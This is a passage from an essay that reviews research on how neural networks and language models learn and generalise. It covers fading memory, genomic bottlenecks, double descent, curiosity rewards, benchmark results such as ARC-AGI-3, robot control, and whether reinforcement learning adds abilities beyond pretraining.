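Their first attempt had no buffer, and it made the models slightly worse. The models misspelled words, apparently because the fading disrupted links between pieces of the same word. People remember the last few words almost perfectly for a moment, so Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer. With a buffer of 10 tokens, the fading models did better than the ordinary ones:

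| Training text | Change in loss | Change in score on the BLiMP grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | −0.0135 | +1.0 percentage points |
| 100 million words | −0.0207 | +2.3 percentage points |

A loss lower by 0.0207 means that the model gave each correct token about 2% more probability on average. This improvement is about as large as the difference between two ordinary runs with different starting weights, so the researchers could detect it reliably only because they had paired the models. They added the buffer after seeing the first attempt fail, which warrants some caution. But they chose it using only the smaller collection, and it also helped on the larger one.

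Giving the models a fading, more human memory improved their grammar but made them worse than ordinary models at predicting how long people take to read each word.

Thamma and Heilbron think the simplest explanation is statistical. Most grammatical links in a sentence are short, and an ordinary transformer has to learn this from data, while a model with fading memory has it built in. They expect the benefit to shrink when a model trains on billions of words. However, the benefit grew when the training data increased from 10 to 100 million words, so nobody knows where the decline would begin.

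The fading also limits the model less than it seems to. Multiplying a distant word's weight by 0.2 makes the word count less, but the model can learn to give that word a higher score beforehand and largely cancel the effect. The fading works as a prior, a starting assumption about which words matter, and a designer could give a model the same prior without thinking about memory.

### A very small genome

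The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, as Patel pointed out, so it must contain rules for wiring a brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) asked whether compressing a network into such a small set of rules could also improve it.

Their "genome" is itself a small neural network. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and gives the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats a cycle:

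1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's connections.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one, and start again.

In the test on handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one had 1,973. After 500 cycles, the rebuilt network recognised 94% of new digits without further training, compared with 98% for an ordinary trained network. Even a genome of 613 parameters produced a network that recognised 79% before further training.

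This shows that a very short description can hold a great deal of ability. The newborn network benefits from its ancestors' training, much as an animal does, but the method didn't save data overall. Each cycle used 10,000 of the 60,000 training images, so 500 cycles amount to about 83 passes through the whole set, while an ordinary network needed about 20.

More surprisingly, compression didn't make learning any faster. On a set of colour photographs, a network rebuilt from a genome 92 times smaller started at 76% and then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. This kind of bottleneck could help explain how a foal walks within hours of birth, but it doesn't explain why children's word learning speeds up.

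Compression had mixed effects on learning a second task. A network that inherited connections for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from scratch. Results were better when networks moved from photographs to house numbers. In that case, inheriting every layer through the genome worked as well as copying all the original weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues passed on only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while the direct copy took 4.8. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because those layers had become too specialised.

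The clearest benefit came from a simulated cheetah that earned reward for moving forward quickly. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, while networks rebuilt from a genome about five times smaller made it run normally. When the experimenters increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner. The ordinary networks had to unlearn sliding and tumbling, which didn't work in the new conditions.

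Here a limit did lead to a more general solution, although the comparison rests on only four training runs. The experiment did not include an uncompressed network with some other penalty on complicated solutions. Shuvaev and colleagues regard their bottleneck as one such penalty, and a different one might have produced the same running style. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) notes another advantage of a compact genome, which is that rules are easy to copy, so evolution can duplicate a useful module of the brain and adapt the copy to a new purpose.

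### Why very large networks generalise

A neural network can generalise even when it has enough room to memorise its training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels and trained an ordinary network with about 1.6 million weights on them. It learned every label, although there was no pattern to find. When they trained it on the true labels, with no added penalty on complexity, it correctly labelled about 86% of photographs it had never seen. This is evidence against the idea that learners generalise mainly because they lack room to memorise. If that were so, very large networks should generalise badly, as statistics textbooks long warned they would.

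Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the wider pattern in 2019 and called it double descent. As they enlarged a model, its error on new examples first fell, then rose to a peak at the size where the model could just barely fit all its training data. Beyond that size, the error fell again, often below its earlier minimum. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern image and translation networks, most clearly when some training labels were wrong.

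Suppose, for example, that a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has one training example, with inputs 1, 2 and 2 and the correct answer 5. If the model uses only the first input, the weight must be 5 to fit the example. If it uses the first two inputs, any weights for which $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ will fit, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

The training procedure picks one of them. It starts with all the weights at zero, and each adjustment changes them in proportion to the inputs. The final weights must therefore be a multiple of 1 and 2, and the only multiple that gives 5 is 1 and 2 themselves. In general, for a model of this kind that starts at zero, training finds

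$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \lVert w \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x_i = y_i \text{ for every training example } i$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of inputs in example $i$, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

| Inputs the model uses | Weights after training | Overall size |
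|---|---|---|
| First only | 5 | 5.00 |
| First two | 1, 2 | 2.24 |
| All three | 0.56, 1.11, 1.11 | 1.67 |

All three models fit the example perfectly, and the largest does so with the smallest weights. With small weights, a slight change in the inputs changes the answer only slightly, which is one kind of simplicity. The largest model ends up with the simplest solution because it has the most solutions available. The earlier argument about sets of policies applies here too, except that training does find the best option in the larger set, if "best" means the smallest weights.

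It also explains the peak in the middle. When a model has just as many weights as examples, usually only one setting of the weights fits all the examples, including the mistakes, and those weights may have to be enormous. A larger model can fit the same mistakes with smaller weights.

The result is exact only for models this simple, and small weights help only when the real pattern is smooth. But there is evidence of a similar bias in more complex networks. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which rule it followed for seven yes-or-no inputs. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible rules, yet simple ones came up far more often than complicated ones. If most settings of a network's weights produce simple rules, training is likely to find a simple rule that fits before it finds a complicated one.

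In *Learn more by training less* (2006), Stefan Frank found that networks like Elman's generalised better when he made the recurrent layer larger and left its connections untrained. The untrained network had more units but could change fewer of its connections, so "limited" and "unlimited" don't describe the difference between it and the trained network very well.

Very large networks still depend on starting with small weights and training for a finite time. A developer with any amount of memory and computation could choose these conditions because they favour simple solutions, so even if they count as limits, they don't result from scarcity.

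### A network that regulates its own learning

One of the few experiments that give a network something like a need grew out of Damasio's theory that information becomes meaningful by bearing on a system's own survival. Man and colleagues built a network that recognised handwritten digits and could also affect its own learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up with change, and if it is too high, each new example disrupts what the network has learned.

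In their set-up, digits from 5 to 9 raise the learning rate and digits from 0 to 4 lower it. The rate starts at 0.005, and after every 100 digits the network goes through these steps:

1. It guesses what the current digit is. If the guess is 5 or more, the rate on offer is higher by 0.0005, and otherwise it is lower by the same amount.
2. It makes two trial runs on the last 100 digits, one at the rate on offer and one at its present rate.
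3. It "ingests" the digit, and so takes the new rate, only if that trial gave the higher accuracy.
4. It learns from the digit's correct label at whichever rate it now has.

Man and colleagues compared this network with one whose rate stayed at 0.005 and another whose rate drifted at random. They ran each 20 times. To change the conditions, they swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for example, every 0 was labeled "nine" and every 9 was labeled "zero".

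From zero to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data, the network with the constant rate was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was slightly behind. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 digits, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network also did best on average when periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, although it was slow to lower its rate once the frequent swaps ended. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

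The published pseudocode doesn't support Man and colleagues' explanation for their conclusion that vulnerability can help a learner adapt. They reason that a network that misidentifies a digit will also mispredict how the digit will affect it. In the pseudocode, however, the change in the learning rate depends on the network's guess, not on the digit's true label. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the 3 has the same effect as an 8, and the network still tests the result before accepting it. A mistake therefore changes which direction the network tries next, but it doesn't expose the network to an effect it failed to predict.

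The remaining procedure is a sensible way to search for a good learning rate. It tries a small change and keeps it if recent accuracy improves. The best control would have used a coin toss instead of the digit to choose the direction of each change, because this would keep the trial runs but remove the need. The random network in the experiment isn't a substitute, since it changed its rate without checking whether the change helped.

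A network with a constant rate above 0.005 might also have coped with the swaps, because the self-regulating network did well by raising its rate and then holding it fairly steady. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with standard optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the size of each change automatically. They argue that methods which average over past adjustments work poorly when the right answers keep changing, and they may be right, but this needs to be tested.

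A simpler way to give a learner a need is to put it into the reward. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an animal's reward is the amount by which an event brings its body closer to an ideal state:

$$r = \lvert H^{*} - H_{\text{before}} \rvert - \lvert H^{*} - H_{\text{after}} \rvert$$

$H$ is an internal quantity such as blood sugar, and $H^{*}$ is its ideal level. If an animal is 3 units short, a meal that supplies 2 units earns a reward of 2. If it is only 1 unit short, the same meal takes it 1 unit past the ideal level, so it is no closer than before and gets no reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can learn from this reward. Hunger changes how the program values food, and therefore what it pursues, but not how it learns. Man and colleagues contrast their network's object, "simply to keep playing the game", with maximising a reward. But their algorithm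 keeps whichever rate gives the higher accuracy, so it has an objective much like any other.

### Moving and being moved

The best-known evidence that control matters for learning comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism moved the other in step with it, so that both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. Only the kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart.

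In 1970 Hein and colleagues raised kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second, so timidity or weakness cannot explain why carried kittens failed to respond.

But the kittens that were carried may have paid less attention to where they were going. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues had kittens that couldn't walk watch toy cars race round a track. These kittens learned to see depth, while others with similar exposure to light but less to look at did not. Held and Hein hadn't controlled for attention. Attention could also explain the result with the two eyes, if kittens stop paying attention whenever they are carried.

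Studies of people wearing prisms that shift everything they see to one side also gave mixed results. Held and his colleagues found that people adapted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They still didn't adapt when they drove the wheelchair themselves, so controlling where they went wasn't enough if they didn't make the particular movement they had to correct. Other laboratories found that people could adapt without moving at all. Active movement probably helps in many cases, but these experiments don't show that it is necessary.

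Newborn chicks allow better control over experience because an experimenter can determine everything they see from hatching. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) describes work at Indiana University, where Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in chambers that contain a single object. The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what an agent saw while moving through them, and trained image networks on the recordings. The training used no labels and relied instead on the principle that two views a moment apart probably show the same thing. The networks then solved the same tasks as the chicks, which involved recognising the object from new angles.

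For this skill, at least, the networks didn't need more data than a newborn animal. Like the kitten that couldn't walk, they learned from images gathered by an agent they didn't control. A direct test of control would compare them with a network that chooses where to look and trains on the same number of images.

*Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, a 2026 review of such studies, proposes that intelligence develops when a flexible brain adapts to the experience its body provides. Eyes, ears and muscles filter the world into orderly patterns, and the brain learns from those. On this view, the body is important to learning because it supplies well-structured data. A moving camera in a game engine supplied such data to the networks, although it had no bodily needs such as hunger.

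### Learning to experiment by watching

Understanding the world takes more than seeing depth, and Pezzulo and colleagues claimed that a learner can't do it without intervening in the world. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to do experiments by watching someone else do them.

Lampinen and colleagues' first environment had five variables, A to E, connected by hidden causes that changed in every episode. An agent could set one variable at a time and see what happened to the rest. After five experiments, it had to make a particular variable as high as possible. They trained a second agent only to predict the actions of an expert program that did this well, so the second agent never acted during training.

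The researchers made sure that D never affected E in any training episode, even indirectly. Then they let the agent act for itself in new episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the connection, and used it to raise E almost as much as possible. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four shortcuts, such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations. The agent had learned a method for finding out which variables affect which, rather than memorising the connections.

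A harder version had ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen. In another task, the agent had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects without knowing whether colour, shape or texture counted. It could use a wand to change an object and test each possibility. Agents learned this task much better if they also had to predict short explanations of what each experiment had shown.

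Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the same task to Chinchilla, a language model with no training beyond pretraining. They showed it four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. It could solve new cases where the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations.

Watching can therefore teach a system how to intervene, but three conditions in the experiments matter. The recordings included an expert's experiments, so the system was learning from someone else's interventions. The agent could also act for itself when tested, and follow-up experiments confirmed that it couldn't find the causes by observation alone. And the worlds were small and simple, with few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect further training with feedback on a system's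 own actions to make it more reliable. Their main experiments don't include an agent that learned from the same amount of its own experience, so they don't show how much efficiency a system loses by watching instead of acting.

This is still strong evidence that passive learners can come to understand causes. It is relevant to language models because their training text describes many experiments that people have done.

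### Rewards for novelty

Control is of little use to a learner that doesn't know what to try. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. One remedy is to reward it for finding anything new:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta \, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

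The novelty reward is high when the situation is unlike any the program has met before, and $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and a new room has a novelty reward of 1, the program earns 0.3 for entering it, even though the score hasn't changed.

*Agent57* (2020) describes a DeepMind program that used a novelty reward. It learned a family of strategies, some of which explored a lot while others only tried to score, and learned when to use each. It was the first program to beat the standard human score in all 57 Atari games. R2D2, an earlier program on which it built, had already done so in 52 of them without a novelty reward. The novelty reward can therefore account for at most five of the games, and not all of those, since *Skiing* is hard mainly because the consequences of a move show up much later.

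Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor, MEME, and compares the two. In *Asterix*, Agent57 scored about 2,800 after a billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion, or about 47 years of continuous play. MEME scored 862,000 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Both programs rewarded novelty, so most of that improvement must have come from better ways of learning from the same experience.

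EfficientZero V2 had no novelty reward. It did well in *Asterix* after two hours but failed in *Private Eye*. The programs differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of curiosity, but the results fit the idea that a novelty reward helps a learner find rewards it would otherwise miss and does much less to speed up learning once it has found them.

Gwern doubts that advanced AI will need curiosity as a drive. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that animals are curious because of their particular circumstances. Curiosity is useful only if the world contains surprises that a learner can exploit, and if the learner can remember them and live long enough to benefit. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. A robot cat could start with the skills of every earlier robot cat and need only a few seconds to adjust to its new body.

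Robots that pool their experience can also explore without any one of them being curious. Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery robots and doesn't know which of ten routes is fastest. It can keep 100 robots on each route for a day, and the next day every robot can use the fastest one. Gwern points out that such robots would look more like fanatics than explorers, since each follows one theory until it succeeds or fails.

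This is a good argument against treating curiosity as essential to every intelligent system. But the fleet as a whole is still exploring, and something has to decide how to divide up the robots. Gwern accepts this, and claims only that each individual doesn't need its own drive to explore. His argument is weaker where experience is hard to pool or where ordinary attempts never succeed. For example, a thousand copies of a program that presses buttons at random would still have trouble finding the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

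He also remarks that designs with built-in drives, such as Agent57, "seem to never go anywhere". That is unfair to MEME, which reached the same standard as Agent57 with far less play. The remark is fairer when such designs are compared with language models, which had no built-in reward for novelty and still became much more general than any Atari-playing program.

The table lists what each ingredient did in these experiments and the conditions that came with it.

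| Ingredient | Benefit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences first, or a memory that starts small | One network learned a language on which it had otherwise failed | Later networks learned similar languages without either, and usually did better |
| Memory that fades | Slightly better prediction and grammar | Only with a short perfect buffer; tested on 10 to 100 million words |
| A very small genome | A head start, and sometimes better transfer to a new task | No faster learning; no comparison with other penalties on complexity |
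| More parameters than the data require | Lower error on new examples | Training has to favour simple solutions |
| A learning rate that depends on recognised digits | Continued learning when labels changed constantly | Slightly worse in stable conditions; no control that separated the need from the trial runs |
| Moving oneself | Kittens learned to see depth | Greater attention may explain it |
| Watching an expert's experiments | Agents could investigate causes they had never seen | The agents had to be able to act when tested |
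| Reward for novelty | Success in games where points are rare | A great deal of play; little sign of benefit where points are common |

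## How well trained systems generalise

The leading AI systems of late 2026 don't get hungry or have bodies to keep alive, and none came from a biology laboratory, where Jaeger expects general intelligence to appear. If intelligence depends on having a living body with needs, these systems should do badly on problems unlike those they trained on.

### Unsolved mathematics

An unsolved problem makes a good test because no training text contains the answer. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof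 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof passed all four of his machine checks, including one by a second, independently written checker.

Alpöge chose the problem and much of the strategy. He had been combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the matching setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. Stepanov's argument relies on something like a repeated root of an equation. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the proof imitates one with a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

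Alpöge's guidance may have mattered a great deal. In August, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a lesser new result by extending mathematicians' existing ideas. The ambition was also Alpöge's, as he had planned to work on this problem since he was a student.

Another proof from the same month is of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, two mathematicians thought they had proved it in 2019 but withdrew their paper after someone found what looked like a fatal flaw. The Quantum Insider reported that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model,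 found a proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Aaronson wrote that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Nobody could have produced either proof by recalling it. But Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because its rules are known. A player in an unfamiliar game has to discover the rules by acting.

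### Games that don't state the goal

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. The second test, ARC-AGI-2, has harder rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

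ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player gets a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, with no explanation of either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games avoid language and assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that one tile changes the block's shape, and eventually guess that the shape has to match a mark in the corner.

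The score depends on how few moves the player makes. As The Decoder explains, the measure squares the player's efficiency relative to a human:

$$\text{score for a level} = \left(\frac{\text{moves in the human baseline}}{\text{moves the system makes}}\right)^{2}$$

If the baseline is 20 moves and a system takes 40, it scores 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%, so a score near zero can come from finishing in far too many moves as well as from not finishing. Only moves in the game count, and there is no limit on how long a system can think between them.

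The baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the median player would become the baseline instead, because one unusually efficient run could set the standard for everyone. The change makes high scores easier to get. If the second-best player took 14 moves and the median player 20, a system that took 20 would score 49% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

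Scores were below 1% when the games came out. Faisal gives these results from December 2026:

| Model | Standard set-up, keeping only its own notes | Set-up that also keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The difference between the columns has caused some argument. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the earlier GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. But this harness only gave the model access to its own earlier reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on notes would probably do worse too. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but results with this harness are better evidence of what a model can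 work out.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does more. Models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. Part of the increase comes from rerunning games that went badly and keeping the better score. The harness also includes instructions on how to investigate, and working that out is part of what the test is meant to measure.

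GPT-6 Astra didn't need that instruction. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. R&D World reports that the model averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person in one run that kept its reasoning. In the standard set-up, raising its effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and reduced the cost from $48,090 to $26,098. The cost fell because it needed fewer moves. Extra computation therefore reduced the amount of experience it needed, which counts against the view that scarce computation makes a learner efficient.

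These games don't seem to require a drive to explore either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available language model, which ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in its files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It has no separately trained strategy for exploring, and explores because doing so helps it finish the task. Its weights don't change during the games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

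Discovering a goal is also different from having one. A player that realises the block must match the mark has learned what counts as winning, but its reason for trying to win came from the people who set it to play.

### Controlling a robot

For a system that learned largely from text, controlling a robot is a harder test than working on a grid, where each move has a definite effect. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times in different scenes. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written.

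The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

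The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported a similar pattern in a separate contest. General language models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialised controller did better at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one case a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, and succeeded once someone told it to hold the handles. Memory mattered here too. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it could see a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it couldn't. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

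These failures are some evidence that text can't teach everything about handling objects, but not that a system must have needs, because the specialised controller that did better has none either. Its advantage more likely comes from practice with robots.

### Whether broad training data explains the results

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they show much generalisation. A model trained on most of what people have published, tens of thousands of times more text than a person reads, may rarely encounter anything unlike its training data.

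There is good evidence that familiarity has helped language models. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely, although the procedure was the same. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found a related problem in models from the first half of 2026, which sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training. They could also complete a level without learning how the game worked, and so fail the next one.

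The objection is unclear about what the training data contributed. If it means that the models had memorised the answers, the new proofs refute it, and so do good results on games that ARC Prize keeps private. Developers may instead have trained their models on thousands of similar games. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing everything in the training data, and it would make the ARC-AGI-3 results less impressive. Such training is a much weaker explanation of the Riemann proof, since there is no supply of similar problems with known solutions to train on.

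Some systems do fairly well on the older puzzles with very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles and no ordinary text. Faisal reports that a larger network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that fit the examples, using built-in ideas about shapes and objects, and scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles.

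So a system can infer some new rules without broad training. But Vakde's network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and he chose the earlier puzzles partly because every concept in the test also appears in the training puzzles. None of these small systems could discuss a poem or plan a journey. The systems with the highest scores and the widest range of abilities are broadly trained models or are built around them.

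Broad training doesn't rule out generalisation, though. A mathematician who applies a method from geometry to a problem about primes is drawing on years of reading, and we still give her credit for seeing that it applies. Chollet's formula would rate the models lower than their scores suggest, because they were trained on so much data. But that lower rating reflects only how efficiently they learn, and doesn't explain how they acquired abilities that go beyond their data.

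### Pretraining and what came after

The leading language models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their results can't show that prediction alone is enough. To test that, we need to look at models that have only been pretrained.

Minerva, a Google model from 2022, learned only by predicting text, including a large collection of scientific papers and web pages with mathematics. It solved about 34% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it gave one answer to each, and about 50% when the researchers sampled many answers and took the most common one. The previous best published result was about 7%.

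Pretraining helped much less with the ARC puzzles. Chollet reported in December 2024 that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite a huge increase in scale. OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, then scored about 76%. The gain may not be due to reinforcement learning alone, because o3 had also trained on some of the public puzzles and used far more computation for each answer.

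In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a better comparison, in which it applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers and a required format. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. Reinforcement learning clearly made the model much more reliable, but it's less clear whether it taught the model anything new.

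### What changes with more attempts

Researchers have tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a pretrained model can solve a problem once in 200 tries, it already had the ability in some form. The measure, known as pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

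Here $n$ is the number of problems and $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt. The chance of failing all $k$ attempts is $(1-p_i)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p_i)^k$.

Imagine one model that has a 2% chance on every problem, and another that always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts | 2% chance on every problem | Always solves 90%, never the rest |
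|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 114 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 98% | 90% |

With one attempt, the second model looks 45 times better. With 200, the first one solves more problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in real models. It compares pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of undergraduate problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The reinforcement-trained models' solutions were also already fairly likely under the pretrained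 models. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give good solutions it could already produce, and that it can stop the model from producing some others.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) supports this for at least one family of models. Rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The method didn't work on most other families of models.

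A model can also do well on this measure by guessing. Answers in the American competition that these studies often use are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found that the pretrained models did reach answers by valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, models trained with reinforcement learning kept their advantage on two years of the competition at every number of attempts they tested.

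Training for longer also changes the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, among other areas. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved at any number of attempts tested. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, it still did better than the trained model when both were given extra attempts. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by a reinforcement-trained model, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

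Yuan and colleagues (2025) had better control over what their model already knew. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It learned to combine functions it had never seen together, and to apply longer sequences than any it had practised. Training the model to predict worked solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. The functions were very simple, but this is some of the clearest evidence that reward can teach a skill that prediction on the same examples does not.

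An experiment by Zhang and colleagues in December 2025 helps reconcile these findings. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning added abilities that were still evident when models had 128 attempts at each problem, but only on problems slightly harder than those the model could already solve. It added little on problems that pretraining had covered well, and it didn't help with problems that were far too hard, because the model never earned a reward. Yue and colleagues may have tested models mostly on problems that pretraining had covered well.

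All these experiments used models far smaller than those that produced the results of 2026, so we can't infer from them how much of GPT-6 Astra's ability came from each kind of training. There is also a limit to what we can learn by counting attempts. A pretrained model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

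Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It would need about a quadrillion attempts, on average, to get them all right. If reinforcement learning raised the chance for each step to 95%, it would need about 13. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but it could now find a proof that had been out of reach. Reward can therefore make a large difference on long problems, even if Yue and colleagues are right that it mostly selects from what pretraining supplied.

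## Whether trained systems are agents

Reinforcement learning makes a pretrained model much more reliable on long problems. Some philosophers think it also turns a system without goals into an agent. Others would call the pretrained model an agent already, and some would deny that the model is an agent even after reinforcement learning. They disagree largely about how much a system has to do to count as an agent.

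### Goals as a useful explanation

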